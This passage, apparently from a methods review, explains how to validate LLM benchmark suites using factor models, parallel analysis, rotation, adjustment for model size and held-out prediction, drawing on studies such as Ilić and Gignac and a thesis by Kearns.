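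DecodingTrust-Fair gives a model details such as a person's race, gender, age and education, and asks whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on the gap between groups, and a larger gap counts as less fair. For example, if the model answers yes for 30% of men and 10% of women, the gap is 20 percentage points. In the relabelling test for knowledge against bias, this benchmark scored 0.14, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.24.

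The fairness benchmark correlates negatively with knowledge benchmarks, so it isn't a knowledge test in the ordinary sense. A model that knows more about real income inequality may predict larger gaps and so get a worse fairness score. The comparison does not take the sign of the correlation into account, so it can show that a score depends on knowledge, but not that more knowledge improves the score.

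The evidence for DecodingTrust-Fair is also weaker than for BBQ-accuracy. An earlier factor analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues had linked BBQ to reasoning, so Desai and colleagues had that hypothesis before collecting their data. They chose knowledge as the alternative for DecodingTrust-Fair after seeing a strong correlation in their own matrix, then tested it on the same scores. The result was still 0.14 in both the older and the newer models, but all of those models were in the matrix that suggested the hypothesis.

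The test doesn't relabel every benchmark. OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, had results from −0.62 to −0.52 against reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, strongly favouring its current label. But OR-Bench and the two other over-refusal benchmarks all use free responses scored by the same judge, and the capability benchmarks don't, so the shared format probably explains some of the difference.

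Desai and colleagues have released their scores, so developers of a new benchmark need only run it on some of the same models to apply this test. They should name the rival concept in advance and choose benchmarks in the same format as the new one to represent both the intended concept and the rival.

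## Fitting a factor model to the scores

Desai and colleagues could not tell whether their reasoning benchmarks shared nothing distinctive or whether a broader ability obscured what they shared. A factor model can help distinguish these possibilities. This statistical model explains the correlations among scores by a few unobserved variables, called factors, and includes an error term specific to each benchmark.

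### The equation

The usual form is

x = Lf + e

For one language model, x is the list of its benchmark scores, f is the list of its values on the factors, and e is the part of each score that the factors don't explain. L is a table of loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor. Each loading measures how strongly a benchmark reflects a factor. Researchers usually standardize the scores and factors to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also assume that the parts in e are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another, so only the factors can make two benchmarks correlate.

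Suppose benchmarks A, B and C have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor. The correlation between any two of them is then the product of their loadings:

- A and B: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- A and C: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- B and C: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which is 81% for A, 64% for B and 49% for C, or 65% on average. The rest of a benchmark's variance is its *uniqueness*, which includes random error and any real skill that only this benchmark tests, so a benchmark with high uniqueness can still be reliable.

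In practice, an evaluator knows the correlations and calculates the loadings from them. Multiplying A's two correlations and dividing by the correlation between B and C gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of A's loading. But almost any three positive correlations fit a single factor, so testing whether one factor is enough requires a fourth benchmark. If D has a loading of 0.6, it should correlate at 0.54 with A, 0.48 with B and 0.42 with C. If C and D actually correlate at 0.60, they share something that the factor doesn't explain.

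### The two criteria as loadings

Suppose a suite contains two maths benchmarks and two humanities benchmarks. Benchmarks correlate at 0.74 within a subject area and at 0.24 across areas. Two factors that correlate at 0.32 would produce these figures.

| Benchmark | Maths factor | Humanities factor |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.86 | 0 |
| Proofs | 0.86 | 0 |
| Geography | 0 | 0.86 |
| History | 0 | 0.86 |

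Algebra and Proofs correlate at 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. For Algebra and Geography, the calculation also includes the correlation between the factors, which gives 0.86 × 0.32 × 0.86 = 0.24.

Convergent validity appears as high loadings on the intended factor, and discriminant validity as loadings near zero on the other factor and a correlation between the factors well below 1. If Proofs loaded at only 0.2 on the maths factor, convergence would have failed. If the two factors correlated at 0.98, the benchmarks would hardly distinguish maths from the humanities. A method effect would appear as an extra factor on which, for example, all the multiple-choice benchmarks load.

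### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

In an exploratory analysis, every benchmark can load on every factor, and the data determine the pattern of loadings. Rönkkö and Cho instead recommend a confirmatory analysis, which fixes some loadings at zero beforehand. This suits an evaluator who has already written down a claim.

*AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extreme confirmatory models. One gives each benchmark its own factor and assumes the factors are uncorrelated, so scores on different benchmarks shouldn't correlate. The other explains every correlation by a single general factor. The maths claim requires a model between these extremes, with a maths factor that is distinct from the other factors but can correlate with them. The single-capability claim requires a general factor, meaning one with substantial loadings on every benchmark, but is compatible with smaller factors too.

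Fit indices measure how well a factor model reproduces the observed correlations. Ilić and Gignac (2023) used these cut-offs in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*:

| Index | What it measures | Acceptable value |
|---|---|---|
| SRMR | Typical gap between the observed and implied correlations | 0.08 or lower |
| RMSEA | Misfit, allowing for sample size and the complexity of the factor model | 0.08 or lower |
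| CFI and TLI | Improvement over a model in which nothing correlates | 0.95 or higher |

The average gap between predicted and observed correlations can be acceptable even when one gap is large. In the example with benchmarks A to D, the one-factor model misses the correlation between C and D by 0.18 and matches the other five exactly. The root-mean-square gap over the six pairs is √(0.18² / 6) = 0.07, which is within the SRMR cut-off. An evaluator should therefore look at the individual gaps too, especially those for pairs of benchmarks that share a subject or format.

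### How many factors to keep

In an exploratory analysis, researchers must also decide how many factors to keep. Each candidate factor has an *eigenvalue*, the amount of variance it accounts for, on a scale where each standardized benchmark has a variance of 1. Under the Kaiser rule, researchers keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark has.

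Chance correlations also produce eigenvalues above 1. If 60 language models had purely random scores on 44 tasks, between 15 and 20 eigenvalues would typically exceed 1.

Parallel analysis allows for this by creating many datasets of the same size with no real correlations, for example by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the language models. The researcher keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one from the shuffled data. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogBattery* for 54 language models and 13 tasks. Their second eigenvalue was 2.22, far above 1, but the reference value from shuffled data was 1.82, so the second factor only narrowly qualified. Ilić and Gignac cite research in which parallel analysis gave the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time.

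### Rotation and the size of the first factor

Even after the number of factors is fixed, many tables of loadings imply the same correlations. Choosing among them is called *rotation*. Here are two equivalent solutions for the maths and humanities suite, both with uncorrelated factors.

| Benchmark | Unrotated factor 1 | Unrotated factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
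| Algebra | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Proofs | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Geography | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| History | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Share of variance | 49% | 25% | 37% | 37% |

In the unrotated solution, a general factor explains nearly twice as much variance as the second factor. The rotated solution has two equally important factors and no general factor. Both solutions imply correlations of 0.74 within a subject area and 0.24 between areas, so they fit the data equally well.

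*Varimax*, a common method, gives the rotated version because it is designed to find uncorrelated factors with strong loadings on a few benchmarks and weak loadings on the rest. *Oblique* methods such as oblimin let the factors correlate, and would give the earlier solution with loadings of 0.86 and a factor correlation of 0.32. A *bifactor model* has a general factor for all the benchmarks and narrower factors for groups of them.

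The rule for choosing how many factors to keep also matters. An analyst who kept only one factor for this suite would report a general factor that explains about 41% of the variance. But that factor would imply a correlation of 0.41 for every pair, which is much too low within subject areas and too high between them. The number of factors is therefore hard to interpret without some measure of fit.

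### Why principal components are different

Some researchers use principal component analysis instead of a factor model. It finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models, and Ren and colleagues used one such combination as a capability score. The method has no separate e term, so it treats all variance as shared, including each benchmark's noise and peculiarities.

Principal component analysis makes the first dimension look larger than a factor model does. For benchmarks A, B and C, the first component accounts for 76% of the variance, compared with 65% for the factor. The difference shrinks as the suite grows. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.65, the first component would account for 77% of the variance with three benchmarks and 67% with 20.

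*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first principal component explains 90% of the variance in scores on five benchmarks. Using a component instead of a common factor probably adds only two or three percentage points to this figure, because 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88 between the benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks matters more. In the same study, the coding benchmark HumanEval had a correlation of only 0.04 with the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, so a five-benchmark suite containing both could not have produced a figure as high as 90%.

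The two methods can also rank language models differently. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied both to the same 60 language models and 44 tasks. Rankings on the matching dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73.

### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 HELM tasks. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and used an oblique rotation. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and they interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. A Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, gave a similar pattern.

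The reasoning factor depends heavily on two closely related models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT davinci scored 3.58 and 3.11 standard deviations above average on it, and no other model scored above 1.04. By my calculation from the published scores, the two account for 78% of the variation in scores on the factor.

Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample of 591 language models, with scores on 12 tests. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. They had planned a confirmatory model with a general factor above four narrower ones, but it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly (TLI 0.814).

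The researchers settled on a bifactor model, with a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. They also let three pairs of tests correlate for reasons outside the factors. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. The fit was good on most indices, although the RMSEA of 0.089 was slightly above their cut-off. But they revised the model after seeing the data and tested it on the same data, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it would have been for the model they originally planned.

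The choice of tests probably strengthened the general factor. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU and shared its multiple-choice format. Ilić and Gignac also left out some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test. They acknowledge that the set was narrower than a full human intelligence test and lacked, for example, spatial tasks.

### Eight factors, one factor and two

Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors, using the Kaiser rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. They labelled the factors as skills such as long-document comprehension, domain knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. When they removed 30% of the language models at random, all eight factors reappeared with little change. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few models. However, it is a weaker check than a new sample would be, because every model in the reduced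 samples was also in the full one.

Some of the eight factors may reflect method or difficulty. Classification tasks mostly load on three factors, and tasks requiring written output mostly load on three others. An LLM judge scored most of the written tasks, so the effects of answer format and scoring rule are hard to separate from skill. Many tasks that are easy for most models load on the first factor, whatever their subject. The factor for social and ethical judgment is weak, with no loading above 0.38.

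At the other extreme, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The benchmarks covered science, maths, coding, following instructions and using a computer terminal, and their loadings ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. They don't report fit indices, so similar benchmarks, such as the coding ones, could still share variance that the factor doesn't explain.

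NeuroCognition is a new set of tests drawn from neuropsychology. Average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks, but scores on one visual pattern test correlated at only 0.09. That test might measure an ability outside the general factor. With only 10 language models, though, the 95% interval for the lower correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, and many of the models scored close to chance on the test.

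### Comparing the structure with humans

Hou and colleagues adapted 13 psychological tasks into text and gave them to 54 open-weight language models. The first principal component accounted for 39% of the variance, partly because of differences in model size. The second dimension was unstable when they resampled the model families.

They also sorted the tasks into five groups that psychologists use, such as working memory and cognitive control, and made the same comparison as Campbell and Fiske. Tasks in the same group correlated no more strongly than tasks in different groups (a difference of −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.07). A language model's scores on other tasks in the same group also did not reliably help predict its score on a task. About 15% of random groupings did at least as well.

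Hou and colleagues had scores from 345 people on five of the tasks. In people, correlations between tasks in the same group were 0.16 higher than correlations between tasks in different groups. In language models, they were 0.02 lower. This suggests that human categories fit people better than they fit language models, but the interval for the difference between the two populations runs from −0.10 to 0.37, so the difference could be zero.

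The adaptations also changed what some tasks measure. In the working-memory tasks, for example, earlier letters and digits stayed visible to the language models, so the models didn't have to remember them. The absence of a working-memory factor is therefore weak evidence about memory in language models.

### Why the counts disagree

| Study | How they chose the number | Solution | Variance explained |
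|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Hull method | Three correlated factors | 82% by all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | Parallel analysis, then revision | General factor and one smaller factor | 65.6% by the general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | Kaiser rule and 85% threshold | Eight uncorrelated factors | At least 85% by all eight |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Parallel analysis | One factor | 75% by that factor |
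| Hou and colleagues | Parallel analysis | Two dimensions | 39% by the first component |

The percentages aren't comparable because some describe one factor, others describe several, and the 39% comes from principal components. Much of the disagreement about the number of factors comes from the methods. Maimon and colleagues used a lenient retention rule and varimax rotation, which tends to break up a general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues kept only one factor, so no narrower factor could appear.

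Correlated factors can also be compatible with a general factor. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, while language modelling and reasoning correlated at 0.22. The formula used earlier for benchmark A gives comprehension a squared loading of 0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22 ≈ 1.00 on a general factor above all three. Such a factor would be almost identical to comprehension, although a sample of 29 is too small to take the figure literally.

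Other differences come from the data. Ten demanding benchmarks of the kind developers compete on are likely to correlate more strongly than 13 narrow psychological tasks. Mixing old and new language models also strengthens a general factor, just as it raises correlations between pairs of benchmarks. To find out how much the methods matter, researchers would need to apply the same retention rule and rotation to all five datasets.

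### What a general factor could be

Benchmark scores usually all correlate positively with one another, a pattern called a *positive manifold*. A general factor summarizes this pattern but doesn't explain it. There are at least four explanations.

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single underlying ability contributes to performance on every test. Ilić and Gignac suggest that in language models this ability might be some general efficiency in processing information.

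The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Test A uses 81, test B uses 64 and test C uses 49. On average, A and B share about 52 skills. If all the skills matter equally, the correlation between two tests is the number of skills they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they each use. For A and B, this is 52 / √(81 × 64) = 0.72. The correlation is 0.63 for A and C, and 0.56 for B and C. A single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would produce the same correlations, so no fit index could distinguish the two explanations.

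A third possibility is that skills start out separate but help each other develop. Learning to read complicated sentences might help a language model learn from maths textbooks, and learning maths might then help it learn physics. Skills would become correlated during training even without a common source.

Finally, the correlations could come from the training data, if developers with bigger budgets buy more of it in every subject. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement (what the models have been taught).

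### Telling the explanations apart

The best evidence would come from changing how language models are trained, for example by giving some models extra maths training and then testing them on history.

| Explanation | Expected effect on history |
|---|---|
| Single ability | A gain only if the training raises the ability itself, with gains on other tests in proportion to their loadings |
| Overlapping skills | A gain only to the extent that history uses the skills that improved |
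| Mutual support | A gain that develops as training continues |
| Shared training data | Little or no gain |

A stronger experiment would train many small models, varying the amount of text about each subject randomly and independently. If shared training data causes the general factor, the correlations between subject scores should nearly disappear. If they remain strong, something else must connect the subjects. Testing the models repeatedly during training would help identify mutual support, which predicts that correlations start low and grow. The results might not carry over to much larger models, but they would show which explanations can work.

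Narrow tests can help distinguish Spearman's explanation from Thomson's. In the example with 100 skills, two tests that each use only 10 skills would correlate at about 0.10 on average, however many questions they contain. A single ability could still produce a high correlation between them. The narrow tasks in *CogBattery* correlate less strongly than the broad benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed, as Thomson would predict, but the two studies also used different language models and methods.

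The evidence about training is only observational. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. A single ability alone can't explain both correlations. Maimon and colleagues found that the top scorers on seven of their eight factors were mostly fairly small models, which they attribute to training data that closely matched the tasks. Their finding supports that explanation, but they looked for matching data after seeing which models had done well. A fairer test would be to predict from a new model's training data which factors it will do well on, before anyone runs the benchmarks.

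## Separating capability from model size

Larger language models do better on almost every benchmark, so a general factor may partly reflect their size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and the general factor in the 579 language models for which they had parameter counts. Scores on the factor rose steeply between 100 million and about 10 billion parameters, and only gradually beyond 30 billion. Because gains slow as models grow, researchers usually use the logarithm of the parameter count (log size), which treats every tenfold increase equally.

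Model size still leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 open-weight models could keep track of what a character wrongly believes. Log size, the amount of training text and instruction tuning together accounted for 44% of the variance in accuracy. Only log size was a significant predictor, but the best model had fewer than half as many parameters as the largest.

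### Partial correlation

The simplest check is a *partial correlation*, which estimates how strongly two benchmarks would correlate if size were held fixed. For benchmarks A and B and log size S, it is

(r_AB − r_AS × r_BS) / √((1 − r_AS²)(1 − r_BS²))

Suppose A and B correlate at 0.64 with each other and each correlates at 0.60 with log size. Their partial correlation, controlling for log size, is (0.64 − 0.60²) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.28 / 0.64 ≈ 0.44.

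We get the same figure by fitting a straight line that predicts each benchmark's scores from log size, subtracting the predictions from the actual scores, and correlating the differences (the residuals). A model that scores 70 on A when the line predicts 62 has a residual of 8. The 0.44 means that models that score higher on A than the line predicts for their size tend to do so on B as well.

Holding size fixed can also make a discriminant test clearer. Suppose two maths benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.64 with a geography benchmark, and all three correlate at 0.60 with log size. The gap of 0.16 is only just above the 0.15 that the maths claim requires. Controlling for log size lowers the correlations to 0.69 and 0.44, which widens the gap to 0.25.

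Controlling for model size requires knowing the sizes. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, reports a correlation of 0.56 between parameter count and average score across 17 models, but this figure relies on estimated sizes for the three proprietary ones. Among the 14 open-weight models, none of the correlations with size was significant. With only 14 models, however, a correlation has to be above about 0.53 to be significant, so size may well matter. When sizes are unpublished, an evaluator can use release date instead, since *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) found that size and release date were the two strongest correlates of benchmark scores.

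Parameter count also leaves out some of what people mean by scale. Two models of equal size can differ in how much text they were trained on and how long they reason before answering, so controlling for size does not control for either. Reasoning effort alone made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's standard scores on ARC-AGI-3.

### Kearns's data

In an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns examined the effect of size in a much larger collection of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Kearns dropped 181 models with incomplete results, leaving 4,395.

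The scores are for 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which earlier language models did no better than the average human rater. The subtasks include working out what shape a piece of drawing code produces, spotting sarcasm, and keeping track of objects as people swap them. All the questions are multiple choice, with between 2 and 19 options. The leaderboard's software takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can't lose points by failing to give an answer.

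Because all 19 subtasks share this format, a method effect could be mistaken for a general ability. The models are also far from independent. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. Kearns kept every model with complete results, so the effective sample is much smaller than 4,395.

### Subtracting the effect of size

Multiple-choice scores start at the guessing rate and level off near 100%, so a straight line is a poor description of how they grow with size. Kearns borrowed the S-shaped curve from item response theory and put log size in the place of ability:

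expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(log size − b)))

Here c is the guessing rate, a is the steepness of the curve, and b is the log size at which a model is halfway between guessing and full marks. Size explained 52% of the variance on Ruin names, a subtask about humorous misspellings, but only 12% on Web of lies, which is about working out who is telling the truth.

When Kearns subtracted these curves, the average Spearman correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance across the 19 subtasks. Model size therefore contributes to the agreement between subtasks, but most of that agreement remains after the effect of size is removed.

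The original correlations were too high for model size alone to explain them. If size were the only link, the correlation between two subtasks would be roughly the product of their correlations with size. Two subtasks as closely tied to size as Ruin names would then correlate at √0.52 × √0.52 = 0.52, and all other pairs would correlate less. The actual average was 0.64. The correlation that remains after controlling for size could reflect a general ability, but it could also reflect the amount of training data or the subtasks' shared format.

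### Putting size into the factor model

Kearns's main proposal, the *structured capabilities model*, keeps size in the analysis as an influence on capability. It has two steps:

- capability = w × log size + u
- transformed score = L × capabilities + e

In the first step, w is how much a capability grows with log size, and u is how much better or worse a language model is at that capability than expected for its size. If w is 0.6 on standardized scales, a model one standard deviation above average in log size should be 0.6 standard deviations above average in the capability. A well-trained model of the same size with a u of 0.5 would be 1.1 standard deviations above average. The second step is an ordinary factor model.

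The software could only fit straight-line relationships, so Kearns straightened the S-shaped curve by replacing each score with ln((score − c) / (1 − score)), where c is the guessing rate, apart from some rescaling. On a four-option test, moving from 55% to 65% adds 0.54 on the new scale, while moving from 85% to 95% adds 1.25. The transformation therefore gives more weight to differences between strong models, whose raw percentages are bunched near the top. The formula is undefined for scores at or below the guessing rate, so anyone copying the method needs a rule for them.

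The rescaling uses a and b from the size curves, but it only shifts and stretches each subtask's scores, which doesn't change any correlations. The rescaling alone therefore adds no information about model size to the analysis.

### What divided the general factor

With raw scores and no size term, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. It had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks and correlated with model size. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by size, and that the same is probably true of Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

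But this comparison changes both the transformation and the size term. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformation but no size term.

| Version | Shares of the largest factors | Share of each factor's variation explained by size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no size term | 72%, 16% | 0.474, 0.419 |
| Transformed scores, no size term | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.534, 0.372, 0.385 |
| Transformed scores with size term | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.379, 0.554, 0.416 |

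The version in the middle row has no information about size, yet its factors split almost exactly as they do in the full model. The transformation must therefore have split the dominant factor, and the size term contributed almost nothing to the split.

This is unsurprising because size feeds into the capabilities in the model, so they still contain its effect. The last column shows that they follow size about as closely with the size term as without it. Removing size from the capabilities would require using u or the residuals, where the largest eigenvalue still accounts for nearly half of the variance.

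The split doesn't rule out a general factor either. Kearns's factors can correlate with one another and, like those of Burnell and colleagues, might have a more general factor above them. Testing this would require examining the correlations between the factors, not just their shares of the variance.

Kearns interprets the three factors as separate capabilities that appear in turn as models grow. The first involves counting, simple formulas and judging sentiment, the second reasoning in steps and recognizing things like sarcasm, and the third keeping track of a situation over many steps. Each starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before, and rises more steeply. The factors may instead partly reflect difficulty, since easy and hard tests of the same ability can correlate weakly and would also improve at different model sizes.

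### Why the fit indices disagree

For the transformed scores, the indices point in opposite directions.

| Index | Better if | Without size term | With size term |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | Lower | 1,547 | 2,127 |
| CFI | Higher | 0.9836 | 0.9782 |
| RMSEA | Lower | 0.0623 | 0.0679 |
| SRMR | Lower | 0.0110 | 0.0135 |
| AIC | Lower | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | Lower | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The AIC and BIC fall when a factor model makes the observed scores more probable and rise with each parameter it estimates. The size term adds five parameters, one for each factor, which raises the AIC by 10 points and the BIC by about 42. Both indices still fell by roughly 3,300, which supports the undisputed point that knowing a language model's size helps a great deal in predicting its scores.

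The first four indices depend on how closely each version reproduces the observed correlations. The version with size has 19 more correlations to reproduce, one between size and each subtask, but only five more coefficients to do it with. Its worse fit means size affects some subtasks in ways that don't pass through the five factors. The effect is fairly small, as the RMSEA is still below 0.07, and even slight misfit raises χ² noticeably in a sample this large.

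Kearns takes the lower AIC and BIC as evidence for the structured model, which is the better choice for relating scores to size. But the AIC and BIC would also favour including size if the factor were a genuine general ability that grows with size, so they can't show that the factor is only a stand-in for size. The transformation is easier to justify because it lowered the RMSEA from 0.0876 to 0.0623 without the size term and from 0.0894 to 0.0679 with it.

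### Predicting a subtask that was left out

Kearns's second experiment compares the structured model with principal components, which an approach called *observational scaling laws* uses as capability scores. Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated five capabilities from the other 18 with each method. He then fitted a regression to the 80% of language models that were weakest on the missing subtask and used it to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. A third set of predictions used only the log of model size.

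| Estimate | Average squared error | Without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Log size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

The structured model had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference between their average errors was not significant (p = 0.64). Kearns's test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Comparing them subtask by subtask is more sensitive, but the difference is still not significant (p ≈ 0.18). About 70% of the difference in the averages comes from a single subtask, Temporal sequences, where the errors were 5.9 and 10.1.

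The comparison also favours the structured model because Kearns extracted the principal components from raw scores, following the original method, but used them to predict transformed scores. Some of the structured model's advantage could therefore come from the transformation. Extracting the principal components from the transformed scores would show how much.

The last row of the table is more informative about the general factor. Both methods predicted all 19 subtasks better than log size did, usually by a wide margin. A pure stand-in for size could not predict better than size itself, so this result counts against Kearns's description of the first principal component as another stand-in for size. Other components could have contributed the extra accuracy, but in the one case Kearns shows in detail, only the first component had much relation to the missing subtask, and the error was 0.467,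 compared with 1.277 for size.

Together, these results support a weaker conclusion than Kearns's. The dominant factor in the raw scores is related to model size, but it also contains information about performance that size doesn't provide.

### Confounder or cause

Whether to remove the effect of size depends on how size affects the scores. The earlier correlations of 0.64 between two benchmarks and 0.60 with log size are consistent with two quite different explanations of that effect.

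In the first case, increasing size makes models more capable, and capability raises both scores. If each benchmark has a loading of 0.80 on capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.75 with log size, the benchmarks will correlate at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 with each other and at 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 with log size. All of the 0.64 comes from capability, so the partial correlation of 0.44 understates the agreement because it removes the part of capability that is due to size.

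In the second account, size is a *confounder*: it raises both scores without raising the capability. For example, larger models may memorize more of the test questions that leaked into their training data. If this is the only effect of size, it contributes 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 to the correlation. The remaining 0.28 comes from a capability unrelated to size, with a loading of only 0.53. In this case, the partial correlation correctly removes the distortion caused by size.

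Capability explains 64% of the variance in each benchmark on the first account and 28% on the second, yet all three correlations are the same on both accounts. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* argues that researchers need to propose and defend a causal structure before choosing what to control for, because a badly chosen control can produce a more biased estimate than no control.

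Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, treat size as a cause. They model each skill as

skill = family efficiency + b₁ log(size) + b₂ log(training text) + b₃ log(size) × log(training text)

The skills then determine the benchmark scores. Family efficiency covers everything else that models in one family share, such as the quality of their data. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted this model to data from 12 benchmarks and 30 families. Reasoning depended mainly on size, knowledge depended on both size and the amount of training text, and instruction following depended heavily on instruction tuning. If they are right about reasoning, subtracting the effect of size from a reasoning score removes much of the reasoning ability and leaves mostly family efficiency and noise.

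The formula assumes, without testing this, that size improves skills. Developers often train models of several sizes on similar data with similar methods, and the larger ones usually do better. That is close to an experiment, so it is good evidence that size affects performance. It is weaker evidence that size does so by improving skills, since the larger models could also have memorized more.

More benchmarks can help distinguish the two accounts. If size works only through a single capability, each benchmark's correlation with log size should be proportional to its loading. In the first account, a third benchmark with a loading of 0.40 should correlate at 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 with log size. If it correlates at 0.55 instead, size must also affect it in some other way. The extra misfit in Kearns's structured model is a small sign of this.

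Both accounts are probably partly true. Larger models can be better at both reasoning and remembering test questions. Controlling for size with a single partial correlation would then remove some real capability along with the distortion, so it is better to address memorization directly by using new questions.

### Choosing an adjustment

The right treatment of size depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

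| Question | What to do about size |
|---|---|
| Which of these models is best at the task? | Leave its effect in |
| Do maths and geography separate among similar models? | Use partial correlations, or compare models of similar size |
| Does a capability score add anything to the parameter count? | Compare its predictions with those from size alone |
| Which developer gets the most from a given size? | Subtract the effects of size and training text |
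| How good would a larger model in this family be? | Treat size as a cause |
| Does training that improves maths also improve coding? | Compare variants of one base model |

Adjusting scores for model size can reverse a ranking, so an adjusted score can mislead when used for the wrong purpose. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters has a reasoning score of 1.5 when models of its size average 1.3, and a model with 8 billion scores 0.4 when models of its size average 0. After subtracting these averages, the smaller model has the higher score, 0.4 compared with 0.2. Its developer may well have the better training method, but a company that needs accurate reasoning should still choose the larger model.

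Adjusting for model size can also hide an effect the evaluator wants to measure. A bigger budget improves capability partly by paying for a larger model, so an estimate of the budget's effect that holds size fixed leaves out that part of the benefit. *Not always towards the null*, a paper on medical statistics, lists this as one of four kinds of *overadjustment*, in which controlling for a variable makes an estimate worse.

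Comparing variants of one base model is the strictest of these adjustments, because the variants are the same size and share nearly all of their training data. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a confounder in data on more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks. It infers a chain in which general problem-solving affects instruction following, which affects mathematical reasoning. The direction of the chain depends on both the adjustment and the assumption that the relationships are linear. The analysis also covers only differences that arise after the base model is trained, so it can't show whether the base models themselves differ in some general ability.

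For the single-capability claim, the evaluator should report correlations with and without the adjustment. Kearns's average of 0.48 after subtracting size is above the illustrative minimum of 0.40 for models of similar size and age. However, Kearns did not adjust for age, and the average covers subtasks of one multiple-choice benchmark, which is an easier test than comparing separate maths and geography benchmarks.

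## Predicting scores on benchmarks left out

A factor model can fit its data well partly by picking up quirks of the language models and benchmarks in the study. A stricter check is to predict scores that were not used to estimate capability. If a suite measures something general, a language model's results on eleven benchmarks should help predict its result on a twelfth.

Prediction can also test whether measuring several capabilities is more useful than measuring one. Psychologists say a measure has *incremental validity* if adding it improves on predictions made from a simpler or existing measure. For a benchmark suite, the obvious simpler measure is the average score.

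### The procedure

With twelve benchmarks and 100 language models, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a target benchmark and leave its scores out of the capability estimates.
2. Divide the models at random into five groups, called folds, and set one fold aside.
3. Using only the other 80 models, standardize the eleven remaining benchmarks, fit the factor model, and calculate the weights that turn benchmark scores into factor scores.
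4. In the same 80 models, fit one regression that predicts the target from the factor scores and another that predicts it from the average of the eleven benchmarks.
5. Use both regressions to predict the target for the 20 models set aside, and record the squared errors.
6. Repeat this for every fold and every target.

Suppose the target scores have a variance of 1, and the mean squared error is 0.25 when predicting from the average and 0.20 when predicting from the factors. The average then explains 75% of the variance and the factors explain 80%, so the gain is 0.05. Resampling the models gives an interval for this gain.

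### How leakage occurs

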